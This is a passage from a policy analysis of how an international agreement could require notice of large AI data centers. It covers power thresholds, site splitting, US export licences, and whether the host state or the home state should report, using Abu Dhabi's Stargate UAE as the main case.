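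A single site that really has 99 megawatts is a minor problem, because it holds almost as much computing as one with 101 and the parties had to set the threshold somewhere, but several such sites working together are a serious problem. A company is unlikely to build four sites just to avoid giving notice, because each needs its own permits, grid connection and staff. It would have more reason to do so if notice also brought inspections or a 180-day wait, and a government that wanted to keep a military project secret would have the strongest reason.

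### A lower threshold, a national total or a look-back

Epoch AI's June 2026 data allow a rough estimate of how many more notices each remedy would require. They include 42 AI data centers operating by the end of that month, a few of which had opening dates that were still forecasts. Twenty-eight of the 42 had computing power equivalent to at least 100,000 H100 chips, a rough proxy for 100 megawatts of recent chips.

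| Remedy | Extra notices among the 42 sites | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the threshold | 9 | Projects divided into smaller parts |
| National total for each company | 9 to 12 | Projects divided among companies or countries |
| Look-back on earlier phases | At least 6 | Projects divided among distant sites |

These are minimums. The data covered only about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI had looked for the largest sites first.

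Halving the threshold raises the count from 28 sites to 37. The true increase would be larger, because small sites are most likely to be missing from the data. A lower threshold also covers more ordinary data centers. The builder of the four regional sites would have to report them at a threshold of 50 megawatts, but could divide its next project into seven sites to stay below it. Lowering the threshold is therefore a poor response to splitting, though it is a reasonable response to better chips.

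If the threshold applied to a company's national total, a company over it would have to report each of its sites. That would add nine smaller sites, six of them Google's. Three others have no owner listed in the data, so the table gives a range. The agreement would need a minimum size per site, perhaps 10 megawatts, or companies would have to report every server room. Each company could also file one list instead of a notice for every site. The data show 12 chip owners, so there would be about a dozen lists.

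A *look-back* adds what a builder has already built at a site to what it plans next. At least six of the 28 large sites grew only in steps of less than 100,000 H100-equivalents, so none of the six would have needed a notice if each phase counted separately. All six passed 100,000 within two years of their first entry in the data, but a two-year look-back would be too short for slower campuses. Microsoft may take a decade to build all the additional data centers approved for Mount Pleasant, according to *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026). The cumulative count suggested for expansions like Abilene's needs no time limit and requires only keeping the old notices on file.

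Phases also change after approval. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected four buildings in Mount Pleasant, using 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027. By July 2026, Microsoft had regraded part of the land for a new design, and Epoch AI projected 11 buildings with about 2.9 gigawatts of facility power in 2028. A rule that counted each building separately would have treated these as very different projects, although their total power differed by only about an eighth.

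The look-back and the national total are both worth having, because they deal with different kinds of splitting and together add perhaps 20 notices among the known sites. Companies would have to include planned sites in their lists and file the lists more than once a year. If lists were annual, a company could start a site the day after filing and, building as fast as xAI built its first Colossus, have it running eight months before the next list was due. Quarterly updates, which the proposed US reporting rule would have required, would shorten that gap, and the 180-day wait between notice and operation would close it.

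## Stargate UAE and which state must give notice

Both of Microsoft's Fairwater sites are in the United States, so only one government could report them. Stargate UAE, a data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, involves at least two governments. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is building it for OpenAI and needs American permission to buy the chips. An agreement could require notice from the UAE as the host state, the United States as a home state, or both.

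### The campus in late 2026

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt part of the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents launched on May 15, 2025. They planned five gigawatts of data centers on ten square miles and reserved the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

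The plan for the other four is changing. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The UAE will now probably spread the rest of the project over several sites, some perhaps underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 replied that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review.

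Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are late. In December 2025, G42's partners expected them in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June, the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects an opening on December 1, 2026, but it still listed no power in use on November 18, and its latest satellite image is from November 2025. As of early December, there is no known confirmation that chips are running.

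Khazna, which G42 owns, is developing the data center, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips too. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, and OpenAI will use it. There is no known public record of who owns the land.

"Home state" could therefore mean either country. If the agreement defined it only by who owns the chips, the UAE would be both host and home state, and the United States would have no duty to report a data center built for OpenAI. A better definition is the state where the main user is based, because the user decides what the chips do.

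### The case for the host state

A host state is almost certain to notice a project this large. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The government has to approve the land, the buildings and the power supply, and each approval leaves a dated record.

The host is also the only state that can let inspectors in. American officials can ask G42 for documents, but they can't enter a building in Abu Dhabi without the UAE's consent. Nuclear safeguards and the Espoo Convention generally put the duty on the state where the plant is located, so diplomats would have a familiar model. The duty would also stay with the host if the chips were sold or the tenant left.

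The host state knows less about the computing. A permit file might list 200 megawatts and two buildings but not which chips they will hold or whether OpenAI will use them for training. The UAE could find out from G42, whose controlling figure, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. A government with no such connection would need a law requiring the landlord and the tenant to disclose this information.

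### The case for the home state

The United States has better information on the chips and the users. It approves the chip sales, and it can order OpenAI to disclose plans for sites abroad. The reporting rule it proposed in 2024 would have covered American companies' foreign branches. OpenAI may also decide to use a foreign site before anyone applies for a permit there, and the United States could then hear of the project first.

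The United States also has influence over the UAE. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the chip approvals as part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy". Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for chips. If the United States can obtain those promises, it could probably also obtain a form with the site's location and capacity.

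A home-state duty matters most when the host state hasn't joined the agreement. Treaties don't bind states that stay out, so if only host states had to give notice, companies could avoid triggering the requirement by building in a country that hasn't joined.

| Who has joined | Host-state duty only | Home-state duty only | Both duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and United States | UAE reports | United States reports | Both report |
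| UAE only | UAE reports | Nobody reports | UAE reports |
| United States only | Nobody reports | United States reports | United States reports |
| Neither | Nobody reports | Nobody reports | Nobody reports |

(The home state here is the main user's.)

A notice from only one of the two states would be less useful in some respects. If only the UAE had joined, it could give the location and the power but might depend on American companies for the chip count, though it could make that count a condition of the permit. If only the United States had joined, it could report the chips and the user but could not promise an inspection, though it could refuse the export licence unless G42 and the UAE agreed to admit inspectors.

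### What export licences already reveal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs American export controls. In November 2025 the department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42 has to meet security and reporting requirements, which the bureau monitors, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

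Other licensing rules require information that a notice would also need. An October 2024 scheme for preapproving foreign data centers could require details of their customers. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on chips for China that requires applicants to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

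Until recently, American export controls covered the sale of chips but not the renting of them over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", the export-control score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

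12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

That is roughly one megawatt of IT power. The rule counts linked data centers together, and it also applies if a site takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The United States should learn from the licence applications about sites in third countries where neither the owner nor the user is American.

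Licence files would still be an incomplete source for notices. They don't cover Abilene, because its chips never left the US, or sites that use only Huawei's chips. US law also keeps licence applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. For an agreement to work, the US government would need to make a standing decision to share the few facts a notice contains.

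### Chip quantities in American rules

The number of chips that triggers US government involvement has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It placed few restrictions on the United States and 18 close allies, barred sales to a group that included China, and put most other countries in a middle group. Buyers in the middle group could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and those with a special status could get up to 320,000, according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026, in the same rule that covers remote access.

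In between, officials drafted a replacement that would have required permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that buyers of up to 100,000 chips might need assurances between governments, and that sites with close to 200,000 chips might have to accept visits from American export officials.

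The last column below uses 1.275 kilowatts per H100 and two kilowatts per GB300. The two-kilowatt figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 253,000 H100-equivalents on the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE, which would be about 100,000 GB300s. The table assumes that the draft counted GB300s.

| Rule | Number of chips | Condition | Approximate IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Up to 1,700 H100s | No licence | 2 megawatts |
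| AI Diffusion Rule | Up to 320,000 H100s | Special status for the buyer | 400 megawatts |
| March 2026 draft | Up to 1,000 | Licence after a fairly simple review | 2 megawatts |
| March 2026 draft | Up to 100,000 | Possible assurances between governments | 200 megawatts |
| March 2026 draft | About 200,000 or more | Possible inspections, and investment or security guarantees | 400 megawatts |

The first phase of Stargate UAE would have been right at the 100,000-chip threshold, and the full one-gigawatt project would have been far above the threshold for inspections. The draft's upper tiers were promising for a notice system because they would have involved the host government and put American officials inside the largest foreign sites.

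The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies, and gave no reason, according to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026). *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an administration official called the discussions preliminary. Licensing policy changes too often to be the basis of a treaty duty. An agreement should list the facts that a home state must collect and let each government choose which law to use to collect them.

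### Building permit or licence application

No building permit for Stargate UAE is publicly known, so the date land clearing began has to be used in place of a permit date. The approval date of G42's licence is public, but the application date isn't.

| Event | Date | Time before the projected opening on December 1, 2026 | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch | May 15, 2025 | 18 months | Both governments |
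| Land clearing | June 9, 2025 | Almost 18 months | UAE |
| Approval of G42's chips | November 19, 2025 | 12 months | United States |

If G42 applied after the launch, it did so 12 to 18 months before the projected opening. A permit would probably have come first. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported in October that builders were at work while American export rules for the UAE were still unsettled. G42 (2025) welcomed the approval as a move "from planning to deployment" five months after workers had started clearing the land.

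The licence makes up some of the difference because the application goes straight to the national government, which skips the first reporting step. With 60 days for each step, land clearing would have given other states almost 14 months' warning, and the licence approval about ten. Both are long enough to arrange inspections. But Stargate UAE needed a deal between presidents before it could get its chips, whereas an ordinary buyer might apply for a licence only a few months before delivery.

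A licence file should identify the buyer, the chip and the quantity, but it may not show where the chips will go, because a company with several sites may not have decided. Khazna, for example, already runs large campuses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. A permit identifies the place but may leave out the chips.

### Matching two notices

If both states had to give notice, each could report what it knows best. The host would give the region, power and construction schedule, and the home state would give the user, chip model and quantity. Both would state the expected opening date and the same project number. An international body or the other parties would then compare the two notices.

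Suppose the UAE builds ten sites of 90 megawatts each, which is plausible given the plan to spread out the campus. If the threshold were 100 megawatts and there were no rule on a company's national total, the UAE would report none of them. But the United States would have licensed about 450,000 GB300s for those sites. Other states would learn from the US notice that the chips were going to the UAE, and they could ask where.

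The missing notice could also be the American one. In Abu Dhabi, if land clearing had triggered the duty, the UAE's notice would have been due in early October 2025, more than a month before the United States approved G42's chips. The lack of an American notice would not have been suspicious then. It would be suspicious 180 days before opening, because the chips should have a licence by that point, and a site whose chips have no licence might be using smuggled ones. The 180-day wait before operation should therefore start only when every party with a duty has filed, which would give the builder a reason to remind both governments.

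Suppose the UAE reports 200 megawatts and the United States reports 35,000 GB300s. At two kilowatts each, those chips would need only 70 megawatts, leaving 130 megawatts unexplained.

Some of the gap may come from how the UAE defined power. If it meant facility power, the IT power would be about 167 megawatts with an overhead ratio of 1.2. The rest may come from other licences. SemiAnalysis reports that the 2025 deal allowed the UAE 500,000 top chips a year, 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies, so Oracle could have its own licence for the same halls. G42 may also plan to fill the halls over several years. The other states should ask the United States for all licences linked to the project number, then ask the UAE how many racks will be full at opening. If the numbers still don't match, inspectors should count the chips.

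Small differences aren't worth this trouble. A tolerance of about 25% would allow for different chips and overhead ratios, but it could hide 250 megawatts at a one-gigawatt site. The agreement could also require the states to explain any difference above a fixed limit, such as 50 megawatts.

Semafor reports that G42 was in advanced talks in October 2025 with Google, Microsoft and other American companies. If OpenAI gave up half of Stargate UAE to one of them in 2028, the site's power wouldn't change, so the UAE's notice would stay correct unless it had to name the tenant. American export controls might not require a new licence either, since the November 2026 rule on changes of use is about customers from China and other embargoed countries.

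The agreement would have to require G42 to tell the UAE that its tenant had changed, and the new tenant to tell its own government. If that tenant were French, France would take over the home-state duty for its half, provided it had joined the agreement. Updates should be due before the new tenant starts work, because the change may take only days.

Matching the two states' notices works best when the states have different interests. The UAE and the United States both want Stargate UAE to succeed, and if they agreed to understate its size, their notices would match. China would learn little from the match and would still need satellite images and inspections by people who work for neither government.

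### Sovereignty

The UAE has already accepted considerable American influence over its campus. In 2025 it agreed to work with the United States to check who uses the computing. Its ambassador in Washington presented the chip approval as evidence of mutual confidence (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). There is no known Emirati statement on sharing such information with other countries. The UAE might well object to notifying countries such as China or France, since it accepted American conditions in exchange for chips and would get no chips from them for a notice.

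Disclosing the location of Stargate UAE also carries a security risk. Iran published a map of the site in April 2026, before the location was publicly known. Oracle has since become wary of disclosing where its new Gulf data centers are, according to *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026). If both states had to give notice, two governments would have the location on file, so the home state's form should include only the project number and the country.

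Nagraj also reports that Oracle is offering "digital embassies" in the region. The term usually means a data center where another country's data stays under that country's law. If the arrangement also protects the building from searches, as Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg does, the host state can no longer promise an inspection on its own. An agreement should require both states to consent to inspections in advance.

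China would probably find a home-state duty harder to accept than a host-state duty. Its government has long objected to the United States applying its laws to companies abroad, which China calls long-arm jurisdiction. The chip rules are an example, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sales to companies with Chinese headquarters need a licence wherever those companies operate. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes an American strategy of restricting chips while exporting American technology, infrastructure and security standards.

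Placing the duty on a company's home state would not need to extend American law any further, because each government would report on its own companies. But China would then have to tell the United States which Chinese companies use large data centers abroad, and the United States could use that information to cut off their supply of chips. China could reasonably ask for a promise that no party will use a notice to enforce export controls. The United States would find that promise hard to give, since the same bureau might both prepare its notices and enforce the controls.
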